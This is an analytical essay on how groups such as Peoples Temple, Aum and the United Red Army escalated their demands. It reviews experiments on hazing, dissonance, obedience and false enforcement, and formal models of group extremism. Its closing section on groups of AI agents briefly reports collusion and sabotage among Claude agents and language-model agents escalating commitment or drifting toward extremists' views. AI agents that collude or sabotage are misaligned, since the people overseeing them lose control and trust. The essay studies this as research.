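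Cimino and Thomas (2022), in *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?*, followed six intakes of an American fraternity through inductions of about ten weeks. Recruits reported five times how harsh and how enjoyable the process was, and answered questions that measured solidarity in seven ways. They grew closer, but mainly when they were having fun. Aldo Cimino described solidarity's links with harshness as slight and "dwarfed" by its links with fun in The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022). He suggests in *Study of fraternity hazing reveals little connection to group solidarity* (2022) that hazing may instead drive out uncommitted people. Cimino and Thomas (2026), in *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?*, say there is minimal rigorous evidence for any of the main theories of hazing.

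The effect that Aronson and Mills found could explain a small step early in a person's membership. Recruits made an effort to travel 800 miles to the camp of the group that became Heaven's Gate, and some may have judged a disappointing camp generously because of it. The effect is a weaker explanation for loyalty to Peoples Temple after years of confessions and beatings. Temple members also ate together, campaigned together and looked after one another's parents, and the fraternity results suggest that these activities did more to keep them loyal. None of the experiments involved indefinite discipline, since even the harsh Dutch initiation ended within three or four weeks, with a party.

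### Arguing for something one does not believe

Groups often make members say things they may not believe, as Jonestown's leaders did with written homework. According to dissonance theory, people who speak against their own opinion feel uncomfortable and may change the opinion to match what they said, but only if they have no better excuse for saying it. In a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, students told a stranger that a tedious task was enjoyable. Students paid one dollar to do this later rated the task more highly than those paid twenty. According to the theory, this was because one dollar was too little to justify the lie.

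Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. They told some students to write an essay against their own views, and asked others to write it while reminding them that they could refuse. Dissonance theory predicted that the students who felt free to refuse would change their minds more. This procedure, called induced compliance, became the standard test of the theory, but most of the experiments were very small. One from 1983 had ten people in each condition and reported an effect several times larger than is usual in social psychology.

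Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated an improved version of that experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, recruiting 4,898 students. In most places the essay topic was a rise in tuition fees, and students rated their agreement with it from 1 to 9 (strong agreement). One group wrote arguments for the rise after being reminded that they could decline, and a second group was told to write them. A control group suggested other matters for the university to look into.

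Students who heard the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it made no difference to their opinions. Students who felt free ended at an average of 2.60, compared with 2.66 for those who had followed an instruction and 2.14 for the control group. Writing the arguments had therefore moved people by about half a point, whether or not they thought they had a choice.

Critics replied that even the students who had simply received instructions rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so perhaps nobody in the experiment felt compelled. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that participants in nine earlier studies felt even freer, yet those studies reported the classic effect. They accept that one failed replication does not refute dissonance theory. The students who argued against their own views did feel more conflicted, as the theory predicts,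 but those who felt most conflicted were the least favourable to the fee rise afterwards. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort drives the change. The students may just have persuaded themselves a little by thinking up arguments. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the dispute, adds evidence from outside the laboratory, including studies of military conscripts, and concludes that forced participation generally does not lead people to justify what they had to do.

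The replication suggests that compulsory arguments can shift opinion as much as voluntary ones, but not far. After writing in favour of higher fees, the average student was still strongly against them. The classic theory holds that people change their minds only when they feel free, which implies that compulsory homework at Jonestown would have left residents' beliefs unchanged. If the replication is a better guide, residents who wrote that they would die for the cause may have moved slightly towards believing it. The students wrote for five minutes and gave their opinion at once, so the experiment does not show whether many small shifts add up over a year of such exercises or whether each one wears off by the next morning.

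### Putting more into a failing plan

In the standard experiment on escalation of commitment, reported in Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played a manager who funds research in one of a company's two divisions. Half of them chose which division would get the first $10 million, and the others read that somebody else had chosen. The students then learned whether the funded division had since done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Those who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, compared with between $8 million and $9.5 million in the other three conditions.

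The finding has held up fairly well. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), Sleesman and colleagues pooled the research since Staw's and found that people tend to invest more when they made the first decision themselves and when more money had already been spent. But when failures continued in an experiment described in Bruce McCain's *Continuing Investment Under Conditions of Failure* (1986), people spent extra after the first few and then began to withdraw.

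This suggests that escalation can continue for long only if the group can hide failure. The United Red Army did this by calling the deaths "death by defeatism", blaming the victim every time its method failed.

Staw's result also implies that people find it hardest to abandon a course they chose themselves. Tsuneo Mori, who had introduced the beatings, and Asahara, who dropped the idea of dissolving Aum, both fit this pattern. A new leader who had no part in the original decision should find it easier to stop. But the deaths in the Solar Temple continued without its leaders, so removing the people responsible does not always end the escalation.

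People sometimes go further into a bad course for reasons other than this bias. Aum's leaders killed Shuji Taguchi because he could have exposed their crimes, and that motive explains the killing without a theory of self-justification. Staw's students had no such reason to continue. They also had nothing to lose, since the money and the company were imaginary. The experiment can therefore show that the tendency exists without high stakes, but not how strong it becomes in someone who has given up a house, a marriage and fifteen years.

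### How far Milgram's participants went

People trying to explain mass killing most often cite Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale. In the first, described in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), forty men thought they were helping with research on memory. Each was told to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The machine had thirty switches, which went from 15 volts to 450 in steps of only 15 volts. The shocks were fake and the other man was Milgram's accomplice. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter used four set phrases in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

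Twenty-six of the forty men went all the way to 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, when the accomplice pounded on the wall. Five men stopped there, and nine more stopped at one of the next five switches.

Many writers think Milgram's participants found it hard to stop because the shocks increased in small steps. Someone who has just given 195 volts has no obvious reason to refuse 210, and refusing would suggest that the earlier shocks were wrong too. The same reasoning could apply to Peoples Temple, where Jones extended his loyalty tests in stages. But Milgram never ran a version that opened with a severe shock, so we cannot determine from his experiments how much the small steps mattered.

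In several later versions of Milgram's experiment, participants could hear the victim's voice, and at 150 volts he demanded for the first time to be let out. Dominic Packer compared eight versions in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2008) and found that people were most likely to quit at that switch. The step from 135 to 150 volts was no larger than any other, which suggests that the victim's withdrawal of consent also mattered. People seem to have stopped when they began to see what they were doing as a different kind of act. A leader can try to prevent that by controlling what the act is called, and Asahara's *poa* and Jones's "revolutionary suicide" both served that purpose.

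Two other versions of Milgram's experiment, described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), bear directly on groups. In one, the participant sat with two accomplices posing as fellow participants. The first refused to go on at 150 volts and the second at 210, and both stayed in the room. Only four of forty participants then continued to the end. In the other version, an accomplice pressed the switches while the participant did a minor task, such as reading out the questions, and 37 of forty stayed until the end. Most people at Jonestown and in Aum were closer to the position of participants in this second version, since they cooked, kept accounts or ran a laboratory while someone else did the killing.

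Ethics committees would no longer allow Milgram's full experiment, so later researchers have stopped at 150 volts. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger found that 70 per cent of his participants were ready to go further, compared with 82.5 per cent in the matching version of Milgram's experiment. In *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017), Dariusz Doliński and colleagues reported that 72 of 80 participants in Poland pressed all ten switches. These studies confirm that most people will start giving shocks, but they cannot show how many would continue to the maximum voltage.

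Burger also tested the effect of a single refuser. After an accomplice stopped at 90 volts, 63 per cent of participants were still prepared to pass 150, which is not clearly different from the 70 per cent who were prepared to do so without a refuser. The number of refusers was not the only difference from Milgram's experiment, because Burger's refuser stopped early and gave little reason, while Milgram's two refused one after the other, after the victim had protested. Still, the contrast fits Jonestown, where Christine Miller argued alone. Another 27 residents had walked away or asked to go with Leo Ryan that day, so they were not there to refuse in front of the others, which might have made it easier for others to stop.

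Some of Milgram's participants did not believe the shocks were real. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed his unpublished check on this and found that people who were sure the victim was in pain were more likely to disobey. This lowers the estimate of how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. In Jonestown, Stephan Jones and others similarly treated the first white nights as theatre, but people who go along with an act because they think it is not serious still get used to going along.

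### Orders or a shared cause

Milgram thought his participants had stopped seeing themselves as responsible and had become instruments of the experimenter. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher reject this in *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012), arguing that the participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific work he represented. They call this engaged followership. On their account, people who do terrible things for a leader usually think they are helping with something worthwhile, and put thought and effort into it.

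Their best evidence comes from how people responded to a direct order. Only the last of the experimenter's four phrases, "You have no other choice", was unmistakably an order, and in Burger's replication nobody who heard it carried on. That could be because it always came last, after a person had resisted three times. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney therefore gave different people different phrases in *Nothing by Mere Authority* (2014). Participants used a computer to choose insulting words for increasingly likeable groups of people. They kept going longest when the instructions appealed to the needs of the research, and gave up soonest when they received a direct order. However, this task was much easier to carry out than giving someone electric shocks.

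Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz raise a more serious objection in *Normalizing Trust* (2017), which studied recordings of interviews held minutes after Milgram's sessions. Obedient participants seldom mentioned science and most often said they had not thought the man was really being harmed. Trust in the experimenter may therefore have mattered more than devotion to his cause. People do not always know or admit their own motives, but these statements were made at least as close to the event as any of the evidence for the opposing view.

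Engaged followership nevertheless fits the inner circles better than blind obedience. Tomomasa Nakagawa felt elated when Asahara chose him to kill the Sakamoto family. Annie Moore worked out for herself how the children at Jonestown might die, and nobody had to press her to continue. If Haslam and Reicher are right, a leader who can only give orders is in a weaker position than one whose followers want the project to succeed and can be left to do much of the planning.

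This explanation fits less well for lower-ranking members like Tish Leroy, who went along despite their private objections. They had more to lose by refusing than any of Milgram's volunteers at Yale, who had met the experimenter that day and risked only his annoyance. The experimenter's claim that they had no other choice was false, but it would have been nearly true at Jonestown, where armed guards surrounded the pavilion.

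### Punishing others to look sincere

Milgram's participants faced pressure from one man in authority, but much of the pressure at Jonestown and on Mount Haruna came from other members. People may go along with their peers even on trivial matters. In Solomon Asch's experiments of 1951, several accomplices gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and 74 per cent of participants agreed with them at least once. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) studied how people who conform in this way respond to someone who refuses to agree.

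Their first experiment was a wine tasting for 52 students. Each had three cups of non-alcoholic wine, all from the same bottle, but the third also contained vinegar. Computer messages, supposedly from four other tasters, praised the first cup and rated the second below even the vinegary one. Each student then rated the cups, and just over half rated the second below the first. After that, a last taster disagreed with the others and rated the first two cups the same. The students then graded the other tasters' skill, either openly or in secret.

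Students who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter lower than the others when their grades were public, but higher when the grades were secret. Students who had not gone along favoured the dissenter in both cases. Some of those who marked the second cup down may really have tasted a difference, since eleven students rated it above the first. But students who did taste a difference would have had no reason to grade the dissenter differently in secret.

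The second experiment replaced the wine with a passage of deliberate nonsense by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the students believed was by a Harvard philosopher. Students who graded it privately gave it between a C and a D on average. Those who graded it after four others had praised it gave it about a B minus. Again, students who joined in the praise judged a lone critic more harshly in public than in private.

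Such punishment would be pointless if everyone saw through it, but in a third experiment, punishing a critic made a person's praise look more sincere. 45 students read about a person who had praised the same passage in front of others, and guessed what that person had privately thought of it. The guesses averaged 7.7 out of 10 when the person had also given a critic a low mark for competence, and 6.3 when the person had treated everyone alike. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, object that audiences are often alert to people punishing critics to look sincere. They add that it matters whether people go out of their way to give an opinion of a dissenter or have to give one, as in the wine tasting, where everyone had to grade everyone.

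That distinction helps in interpreting the real cases. Criticism at the Temple's evening rallies and the beatings on Mount Haruna were compulsory, so joining in revealed little about a person's motives. Lue Ester Lewis, however, shouted at Christine Miller unprompted. Willer and colleagues suggest that Miller's critics may have been hiding their own doubts, but admit that nobody will ever know.

The experiments also suggest why the residents might have enforced something so extreme. In a pilot version of the wine tasting, students refused to agree when the majority praised the vinegary wine. People seem to need some doubt about the right answer before they will conform and punish. Willer and colleagues think earlier rehearsals at Jonestown created that doubt by leaving people unsure whether the drink was deadly. But most adults probably did not think the last meeting was a rehearsal, so the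 doubt that led them to conform was more likely about whether dying was right.

The students in these experiments were strangers at separate computers who faced no penalty for criticising someone and would probably never meet again. Willer and colleagues expect false enforcement to be stronger in groups that people depend on. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. Years of shared life could also weaken false enforcement, because people who have long known each other may be better at telling when a friend is pretending.

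The historical record allows only a rough comparison between public and private behaviour. Leroy's letters to Jones are consistent with conformity without conviction. False enforcement cannot explain why two members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves after the others had died, because they had nobody left to impress.

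## Models of how a group's demands can rise

None of the experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when the same small pressure acts on a group hundreds of times. A model can show where that process would lead, given assumptions about who is in the group and what rule they follow. The people in a model are imaginary, so it cannot prove what happened at Jonestown, but it can show what conditions a theory requires. Theories that sound alike can require opposite conditions, since some of these models work only if members can leave and others work best if nobody can.

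### When the moderates leave

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, compared groups that lose members to a cooling cloud of atoms. Physicists can cool such a cloud by trapping it behind a barrier that only the fastest atoms cross. Each atom that escapes takes more than the average energy with it, so the rest become colder. Yudkowsky suggested that something similar happens to a group after a scandal or a failed prophecy, because the sceptical members who had been restraining the others leave first. One of his examples is the movement around the novelist Ayn Rand, which split when members learned of her long affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden. Many followed Branden into a looser version of her philosophy, and most of those who stayed with Rand were her firmest believers.

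A group's demands can rise as its less tolerant members leave. Suppose ten members can tolerate demands of up to 1, 2, 3 and so on to 10, respectively. The group sets its demand two points below the average tolerance, and anyone who tolerates less than that leaves.

| Round | Tolerances of those present | Average | Demand | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1, 2 and 3 |
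| 2 | 4 to 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 to 10 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 to 10 | 8 | 6 | Nobody |

Five members remain, and the demand has risen from 3.5 to 6, although nobody has become more tolerant. The process stops because the least tolerant person left can only just accept a demand of 6. How far the demand rises depends on how much allowance the group makes for its less willing members. If the group set the demand three points below the average, seven people would stay and the demand would stop at 4. If it set the demand only one point below, three would stay and the demand would reach 8.

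If nobody can leave, the average stays at 5.5 and the demand at 3.5. The three least willing members are unhappy, but their presence keeps the demand lower for everyone else. Sealing a group removes this mechanism as long as the people who object still have a say. Yudkowsky describes a mailing list on which a few members insulted the libertarians until most of them left. Most of the remaining libertarians stopped posting, which shifted the discussion as much as if they had left too. Killing members affects the average in the same way as their leaving, and the leaders on Mount Haruna killed those they considered weakest.

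Evaporative cooling alone cannot raise a demand beyond what the most tolerant founding member would have accepted. But Yudkowsky did not think it always worked alone. He added that the remaining members may encourage one another, and that undecided members hear only one side once the moderates have left. In that case some people do change their minds, and stopping members from leaving would not prevent it.

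Yudkowsky was trying to explain why groups come back stronger after a shock. Thomas Kelly's work on *When Prophecy Fails* has since cast doubt on whether they usually do, but Yudkowsky's mechanism requires only that some members find a demand too high and are able to leave.

### How one confident member can move a closed group

A group's opinions can also become more extreme even if no one leaves. In hundreds of experiments since the 1960s, psychologists have asked groups to discuss a question freely and agree on an answer, and the answer has usually been more extreme than the average of the members' first opinions. The shift is smaller when the discussion follows a formal procedure or has a time limit.

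Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch offer one explanation in *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme*. Each simulated person has an opinion between -1 and 1 and a degree of uncertainty about it. When two people meet, each moves towards the other's opinion, but someone who is certain gives very little weight to a distant view. With the values from one of their simulations, an uncertain moderate at 0 who meets a very certain leader at 1 moves about a third of the way to the leader and becomes less uncertain, while the leader does not move. After enough meetings, a single leader drew all ten moderates to the extreme.

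The result depends on how certain people are compared with one another. When the leader was only slightly more certain than the rest, the group settled near its original average. When everyone was fairly certain, the group split into separate camps and never agreed. Practices that make members distrust their own judgement, such as Aum's use of a tape to tell new members that their doubts were illusions, could therefore matter more than the leader's eloquence. But people in this model only move towards opinions that somebody already holds, so the group cannot end up more extreme than its leader was at the start.

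### Competing to look devoted

In Oliver Habryka's account of why some groups in and around the rationalist community went wrong, a group can pass that limit. The process starts with an ordinary wish to fit in. The members share a demanding standard, such as devotion to God or doing as much good as possible, and they respect people who seem to live up to it. Members who feel insecure, or who are competing for something scarce, try to show a little more devotion than those around them. The standard is only what members think other members expect, so each display of devotion raises it for everyone.

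Habryka thinks that moderates then leave, which speeds the process up, but the contest can continue even if nobody leaves. Suppose the same ten people cannot leave, and each starts by showing 3.5 points of devotion. In each round, five insecure members aim half a point above the previous round's average, and the other five match it, so the average rises by a quarter of a point. After 26 rounds it reaches 10, a level only one of the ten would have tolerated at the beginning, and under this rule it keeps rising. The other nine have gone past their own limits because falling behind seemed worse.

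Sealing a group may make this contest fiercer, since a person who could join another group has less to lose by falling behind in this one. Habryka therefore advises people to belong to more than one group. He also warns against secrecy, because it keeps outsiders from telling members that their standard has become absurd. Members of a sealed group would still have little reason to compete unless they feared losing something, such as their rank, their food or their lives.

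The danger also depends on what the members compete over. Monks who try to outdo one another may meditate all day and harm mainly themselves, but Mori and Nagata competed over readiness for war, so each round made violence more likely.

The account's main weakness is that people compete to look devoted almost everywhere, including in offices and sports clubs, but this rarely leads to killing. Habryka answers that groups that push their members to extremes tend to make enemies or destroy themselves, so most surviving groups are moderate. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any peaceful group can count as a survivor. Habryka calls the account his leading guess and gives it at most even odds of explaining the cases he had in mind.

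### The Emperor's Dilemma

People who compete to show devotion may all sincerely value what they display. By contrast, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, modeled how people could come to enforce a norm that nearly all of them privately oppose. Two of the three researchers later tested the psychology that the model assumes, in the wine-tasting experiments on false enforcement.

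One simulation placed 1,000 people on a grid, where each could see only eight neighbours. A handful were true believers whom no pressure could move. All the others opposed the norm, with conviction ranging from 0 to 0.38. In each round, the pressure on a person was the share of neighbours pressing others to comply minus the share pressing others to disobey. Opponents complied if the pressure exceeded their conviction. If it did so by more than 0.125, or one neighbour in eight, they also started pressing others to comply, in order to look sincere. True believers pressed others only while enough of their neighbours were disobeying.

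In a model with five believers in a norm and 995 opponents, the believers had no effect when they were scattered. When they lived side by side, almost everyone ended up complying with the norm and enforcing it. An opponent with three believers among eight neighbours feels a pressure of 0.375, enough to make about two-thirds of opponents enforce the norm. Their enforcement then adds to the pressure on the next ring of people. Once everyone nearby is complying, the believers have no reason to press anybody, and they could leave without the norm collapsing. Adding an equal number of immovable opponents did not stop the norm from spreading.

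The norm spread only because people had a misleading view of the whole population. When everybody could see everybody else, believers had to make up about a third of the population before the rest gave in. The norm also spread less often when Centola and colleagues replaced more than 1 per cent of local ties with random ones across the grid, and above 10 per cent it never spread. People with distant contacts get a more representative sample of what others are doing, and neighbouring groups of enforcers no longer overlap enough to spread the norm.

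This makes the model hard to apply to small groups. The 29 adults on Mount Haruna lived in a few huts and could all see one another. Mori and Nagata made up 7 per cent of them, far below a third, so under this rule the others should have ignored them. The most likely reason they did not is that a leader's pressure counts for more than an ordinary comrade's, whereas the model gives everyone equal weight. Peoples Temple fits the model better, because Jones started with his inner circle, then a wider group of leaders, before he tested the whole community, much as the simulated norm spreads outwards from a small cluster.

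The model also suggests why such a norm could last. If everyone is already enforcing it, no single person gains by stopping, even if nobody believes in the norm and all the members can see one another. A leader who used fear to get a group into that state might not need to keep frightening people.

Real neighbours, unlike the simulated ones, can confide in each other. Centola and colleagues mention a 2003 study by James Kitts of five vegetarian housing cooperatives. Residents judged others' views more accurately where they dealt mostly with people close to them, because they told their friends when they had broken the rules. This suggests that small circles of friends should expose an unpopular norm instead of spreading it. Jonestown's rule that partners and relatives must criticise one another in public would have strongly discouraged such confidences.

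When people in the simulation gradually came to believe in the norm they had been enforcing, the norm fell apart. Converts no longer needed to prove their sincerity, so they stopped pressing their neighbours, and the remaining opponents started to disobey. In one run, everybody except the original believers was enforcing the norm by time step 80, but by step 600 two-thirds of the population had stopped complying. The collapse depends on the model's assumption that new converts have weak convictions. It would not have happened if they had been as fierce as the first believers.

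### Why strictness can stop rising

Many strict groups keep much the same rules for generations. *Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) explains how odd and burdensome rules can benefit rational members. A religious service or a commune is worth more to each person when the others participate fully. Free riders, who enjoy what a group produces without contributing much, lower its value for everybody. Leaders find it hard to measure enthusiasm, but they can see whether someone wears the required clothes. Such rules put off people who meant to contribute little. They also make life outside the group less rewarding, so members put more effort into the group.

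In real groups, this is hard to separate from indoctrination or a taste for hardship. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, therefore tested it in a laboratory game that an Oxford University Press blog post (2013) called "completely devoid of ideologies". Four players had ten tokens each. Each token a player kept paid them one experimental dollar, and each token given to the group paid all four players 40 cents. The players earned the most together if everyone gave all their tokens, but each earned more individually by keeping their own. In a second version, players chose to give up between 5 and 45 per cent of what their kept tokens would earn, and nobody received that money. The experimenters grouped players who had made similar choices and applied each group's average choice to all its members.

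Players who chose larger sacrifices ended up in groups with fewer free riders and higher contributions. They could expect to gain overall but ran a greater risk of losing.

The payoffs in this game show why strictness can settle at a certain level. If four players give two tokens each and there is no sacrifice, each earns 11.20. If a sacrifice of 40 per cent brings together people who give eight tokens each, they earn 14 each. But if it raises their gifts only from two tokens to three, they earn 9 each, less than they would without the sacrifice. A new rule benefits members only if it changes who joins or how much they contribute. Once additional rules do neither, they only reduce earnings, and members who are free to leave will prefer a slightly laxer group.

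Leaving may also be unattractive because the group provides goods that members can't easily get elsewhere. Makowsky's *Religious Extremism, Clubs, and Civil Liberties* (2009) extended the model to a population of competing groups and found that extreme groups do better when they can provide close substitutes for ordinary goods, and that better access to public services can reduce their share of the population. Peoples Temple, for example, offered its elderly members lifelong care, which someone with a decent public alternative would have had less reason to accept.

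Iannaccone applies the theory to lethal demands in *The Market for Martyrs* (2006), arguing that suicide attacks are rare because few groups want them, not because few people would volunteer. Groups have even less reason to want mass suicide, since no group is left to benefit. This may be why most strict groups never come near it, but it does not explain Jonestown or Heaven's Gate. The theory also does not explain why extra demands helped religious communes to last but did little for secular ones.

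If members couldn't leave a group, its demands would no longer screen anyone out, and the risk of losing members to other groups would no longer limit how strict it became.

### When every tie runs through the leader

A leader may be able to keep raising demands because members who object never find one another. *A Behavioral Micro-foundation for Cross-sectional Network Models* (Butts and Murray-Watters, 2026) examines when a group can stay that way. It uses a model from Yu and colleagues (2021) in which people form or drop ties because each tie is a burden and because they dislike being in a group with strangers. A stranger is anyone with whom they have neither a direct tie nor a shared contact.

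In a group of ten, made up of a leader and nine members who deal only with the leader, no one is a stranger because all the members share the leader as a contact. Two members who became friends would take on the burden of a new tie and gain nothing. A member who broke with the leader would have one less tie to maintain but become a stranger to the other nine people. The arrangement is therefore stable as long as the burden of a tie is more than zero but less than nine times the discomfort of having one stranger in the group. A leader can help keep it stable by making friendships risky and encouraging members to distrust people they do not know.

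Butts and Murray-Watters simulated 100,000 networks with different values for the two motives and found two ways for the leader to lose control. If ties become attractive in themselves, members form many of them and the leader is no longer central. If members stop minding strangers while ties are still a burden, the ties disappear and the group dissolves. Both changes are fairly abrupt, so a group can look securely centralised until shortly before the leader loses control. The simulations also varied whether one person could impose a tie or both had to agree to it. This had little effect on most groups, but made some much more centralised and others less so.

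Aum resembles this network, since its members looked to Asahara for guidance and had few independent friendships. Jonestown resembles it less, because residents lived and worked side by side all day. The model represents only whether two people have a tie, so it does not distinguish between workmates and people who could safely tell each other that the leader was wrong.

The shape of the network also changes the outcome of the Emperor's Dilemma. If the leader is each member's only contact, all the pressure on members comes from the leader. Under the rule Centola and colleagues used, a single believer at the centre could then make everyone comply. But members with no ties to one another could not keep each other in line, so they would start to disobey whenever the leader stopped pressing them.

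### Observations that would tell the models apart

Evaporative cooling requires people to leave before demands rise, so the order of events is one test of it. In Heaven's Gate that order is uncertain. If half the members left before the Class began, their absence may have allowed the leaders to impose such strict rules. If the rules drove them out, something else had already made the leaders stricter. The order is clearer at Jonestown, where loyalty tests spread to everyone during the last fourteen months, although very few people got away in that time. Cooling may have shaped the group that went to Guyana, but it cannot explain what happened there.

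A contest can take a group beyond anything its members originally accepted, which neither cooling nor the pull of a confident leader can do. The United Red Army's killing of loyal comrades on Mount Haruna went beyond anything the group had accepted when it assembled there, which is evidence for a contest. The final demand at Jonestown is weaker evidence, because Jones had proposed collective death years before.

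If competition among members was driving up a group's demands, the least secure members should have made the most extreme offers. Researchers could test this with Jonestown's written homework, which survives under the writers' names, by comparing the answers of people who had recently been in trouble with those of people in good standing. What we know of Jones's sons fits the prediction, since their position was safer than anyone else's and they were among the least impressed by his emergencies.

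A lone dissenter can show whether people are really enforcing a norm or only expect others to. Centola and colleagues point out that if nobody would actually punish dissent, one person who speaks up can end the conformity, as the child does in Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes." Christine Miller's protest at Jonestown did not have this effect, so the pressure there was real, whatever the people shouting at her believed.

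The models also predict different outcomes once the leader is gone. Most of Aum's members left after the arrests of 1995, as we would expect if their ties to the group depended on Asahara. In the Solar Temple, the deaths continued after the leaders were gone, so the remaining members must have sustained one another's belief. The same evidence is consistent with sincere conviction, which none of these models rules out.

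Iannaccone's model predicts long periods in which a group is strict but doesn't become stricter. Heaven's Gate nearly fits this pattern for much of the time after 1976, when members followed detailed rules but nobody asked them to die. A contest in devotion should have kept raising the demands throughout those years, unless members felt secure enough not to compete. But no weighing of gains and losses to the group can explain its members' suicides in 1997, because they ended the group.

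## What groups of AI agents have done

AI agents are harder to predict than the imaginary people in these models, who follow rules that a researcher wrote. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Agents in a group influence one another through written messages, much as people do. They are also the only fast minds that anyone can watch in groups today. If norms can escalate as fast as a group thinks, we might see it first in groups of agents.

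Agents already work faster than people can follow. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how, in September, dozens of agents running the company's language model, Claude, wrote a complete proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the agents averaged more than 800 lines a minute. By November, a newer version of Claude had done the same in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof using a shared database and several layers of safety controls.

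A mistake in a shared database could reach all 1,000 agents, but Lean rejects any proof step that does not follow from the earlier ones. This gave the proof team the kind of external check that steadied some of the groups in Ozy Brennan's interviews. Lean would not catch a bad habit, such as ignoring an instruction that slows the work down.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in other groups of Claude agents, and warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to serious failures in a group. Agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and clear answers, but do worse with long-lived peers who have their own goals and no clear rank. Collusion and sabotage can happen without any norm escalation, so experiments that follow agents' decisions and opinions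 through a discussion are more relevant to norm escalation.

### Escalation of commitment in one agent and in two

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted Barry Staw's investment experiment for o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, and ran 6,500 trials. Staw's students had given about $13 million of $20 million to a failing division they had chosen earlier. In the version closest to his, the model gave $4.65 million on average and never more than $8 million. It gave slightly more, $5.18 million, when a predecessor had made the first choice, though people tend to give less in that case. In another version, the model advised an executive who wanted to put more money into a failing division, and it did not support the plan in any of 500 trials.

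The model apparently did worse when two copies exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding than when one copy decided alone. When the two copies were peers who had to decide together, 99.2 per cent of the pairs escalated their commitment to the failing division, compared with 46.2 per cent when one copy was the executive and the other an assistant who could only advise.

Hierarchy therefore reduced escalation here, whereas every violent group in the historical comparison had one or two leaders whom members could not overrule. The nearest human parallel to the two peers is Tsuneo Mori and Hiroko Nagata, who had roughly equal standing in the United Red Army, so neither could easily call for leniency. But unlike Mori and Nagata, who were rivals for control of a group, the agents had no position to defend. They may instead have agreed with each other too readily, as language models often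 do.

The figures for the pairs also contain an error. The average share that went to one of the divisions was 0.462 under hierarchy and 0.992 between peers. There were almost equal numbers of each kind of trial, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but Barkett and colleagues report 0.487. The gap between peers and hierarchies may still be real, but it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

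The last version gave a single agent something to lose by changing course, though only in fiction. The agent played an executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, his job was at risk, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's education. On average, the agent gave this failing division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. No trials used the same business figures without the personal troubles, so we cannot tell how much the troubles mattered. The model may also have been playing its part well, since a novelist would probably have such a man do the same.

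### Five extremists among 104 agents

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, put 104 agents into a simulated congressional election. Each agent had about six neighbours in a network and kept a diary, which it reread before every round. Five agents had instructions to hold an extreme position whatever the others said. These five supported an outsider candidate, thought the election was rigged and spread stories of fraud. All the agents then rated their own attitudes on six seven-point scales. The table shows how many points the group moved, on average, towards the extremists' position.

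| Language model | After the first round | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.85 | 2.78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.84 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.89 | 2.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.53 | 0.90 |

The Claude agents at first moved almost as far from their original views as the other models' agents did, then returned most of the way to them, mainly in the second round. The cause is unclear. Rereading their diaries may have reminded them of what they first thought, but the other models' agents kept diaries too.

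In a simulated financial crisis, the number of extremists made almost no difference. When one extremist urged people to empty their bank accounts, the agents shifted by 2.80 points from a survey taken before the discussion. With ten extremists, they shifted by 2.83 points. A single confident agent may be enough, as in the simulation where one very certain leader drew ten moderates to an extreme. But the agents might have shifted anyway, because a discussion of collapsing banks is alarming even without extremists. Chen and colleagues cannot rule this out because they did not run the same discussion without extremists.

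The extremists' position in the network also mattered little. In the Emperor's Dilemma model, a few believers could spread an unpopular norm only if they lived side by side. But in a simulated epidemic, Chen and colleagues found shifts of 3.1 to 3.7 points whether they scattered the extremists, clustered them or gave them the most central places. This also makes it plausible that the agents shifted because they followed one another towards an alarming topic, rather than because the extremists influenced them.

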